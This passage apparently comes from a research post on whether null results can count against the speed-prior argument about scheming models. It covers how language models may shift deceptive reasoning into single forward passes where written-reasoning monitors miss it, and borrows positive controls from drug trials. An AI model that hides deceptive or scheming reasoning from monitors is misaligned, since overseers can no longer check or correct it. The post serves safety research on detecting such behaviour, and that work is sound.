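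Models may also change where they do their reasoning. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most sophisticated known examples of deception in language models still relied on written reasoning. A readout taken within one forward pass would miss most of that reasoning. Smith and colleagues also expect models to do more within each pass over time, so a null result for one generation may not apply to the next. Pre-caching also grows with model size, so a larger model may do more of its reasoning before the position where the experimenter measures it.

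I think the null result in the toy setting is better evidence about the mechanism, because the experimenter can verify what B computes, while the null result in a capable model is more relevant to safety, so neither can replace the other. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about deception detectors. A detector trained on simple cases may well work on complex ones, but researchers need complex cases to test whether it does.

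### When a null result is informative

Drug researchers face the same problem when they try to show that two treatments work equally well. If a trial finds no difference, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have lacked assay sensitivity, which is the ability to tell a working drug from an inactive one. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* describes a review of 88 papers from 1992 to 1996 that claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the claim was based on a test that found no significant difference, and only 23% set a bound on the difference and tested it properly.

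One remedy is a positive control, a treatment with a known effect that researchers include in the same study. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* discusses tests of whether a new drug prolongs the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers can give some participants moxifloxacin, which is known to prolong the interval. If the study doesn't detect that effect, a null result for the new drug means little. Under current guidance, researchers can omit this control if they have tested the new drug at twice the highest exposure expected in patients.

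Both ideas apply to the grid world. The experimenter can retrain the calibration networks for one and three arrows alongside A and B, and check that they still settle 1.6 layers apart. The experimenter can also double the number of extra steps in B's check, which raises the predicted difference to 3.2 layers. The control should closely resemble the main task, because a readout can work on one task and fail on another. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the measure Chen and colleagues used correlated with accuracy at 0.911 on one maths competition and −0.657 on another.

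A null result counts against the speed-prior argument if it meets four conditions:

1. **The reasoning took place.** Replacing the colour inside B, in every place that holds it, changes B's move in the measured episodes.
2. **The readout detected a positive control.** Networks with a known amount of extra reasoning, trained and measured in the same batch, settle later by about the calibrated amount.
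3. **Capacity was scarce.** A does worse if the experimenter removes even one layer or narrows the network slightly, so B had no idle computation to use.
4. **The experimenter stated the predicted size beforehand.** The 90% interval excludes that size, even after allowing for uncertainty in the calibration.

The last condition should also cover the explanations the experimenter will accept for a null result. Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers worried about scheming may interpret ambiguous results in favour of what they already believe. Someone who hopes that ordinary training protects against schemers could do the same, with seven explanations available for dismissing a null. If the experimenter has named the checks in advance and B passes them all, a defender of the argument has to accept that this kind of reasoning can require no extra computation, or make a new prediction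 about a harder kind.
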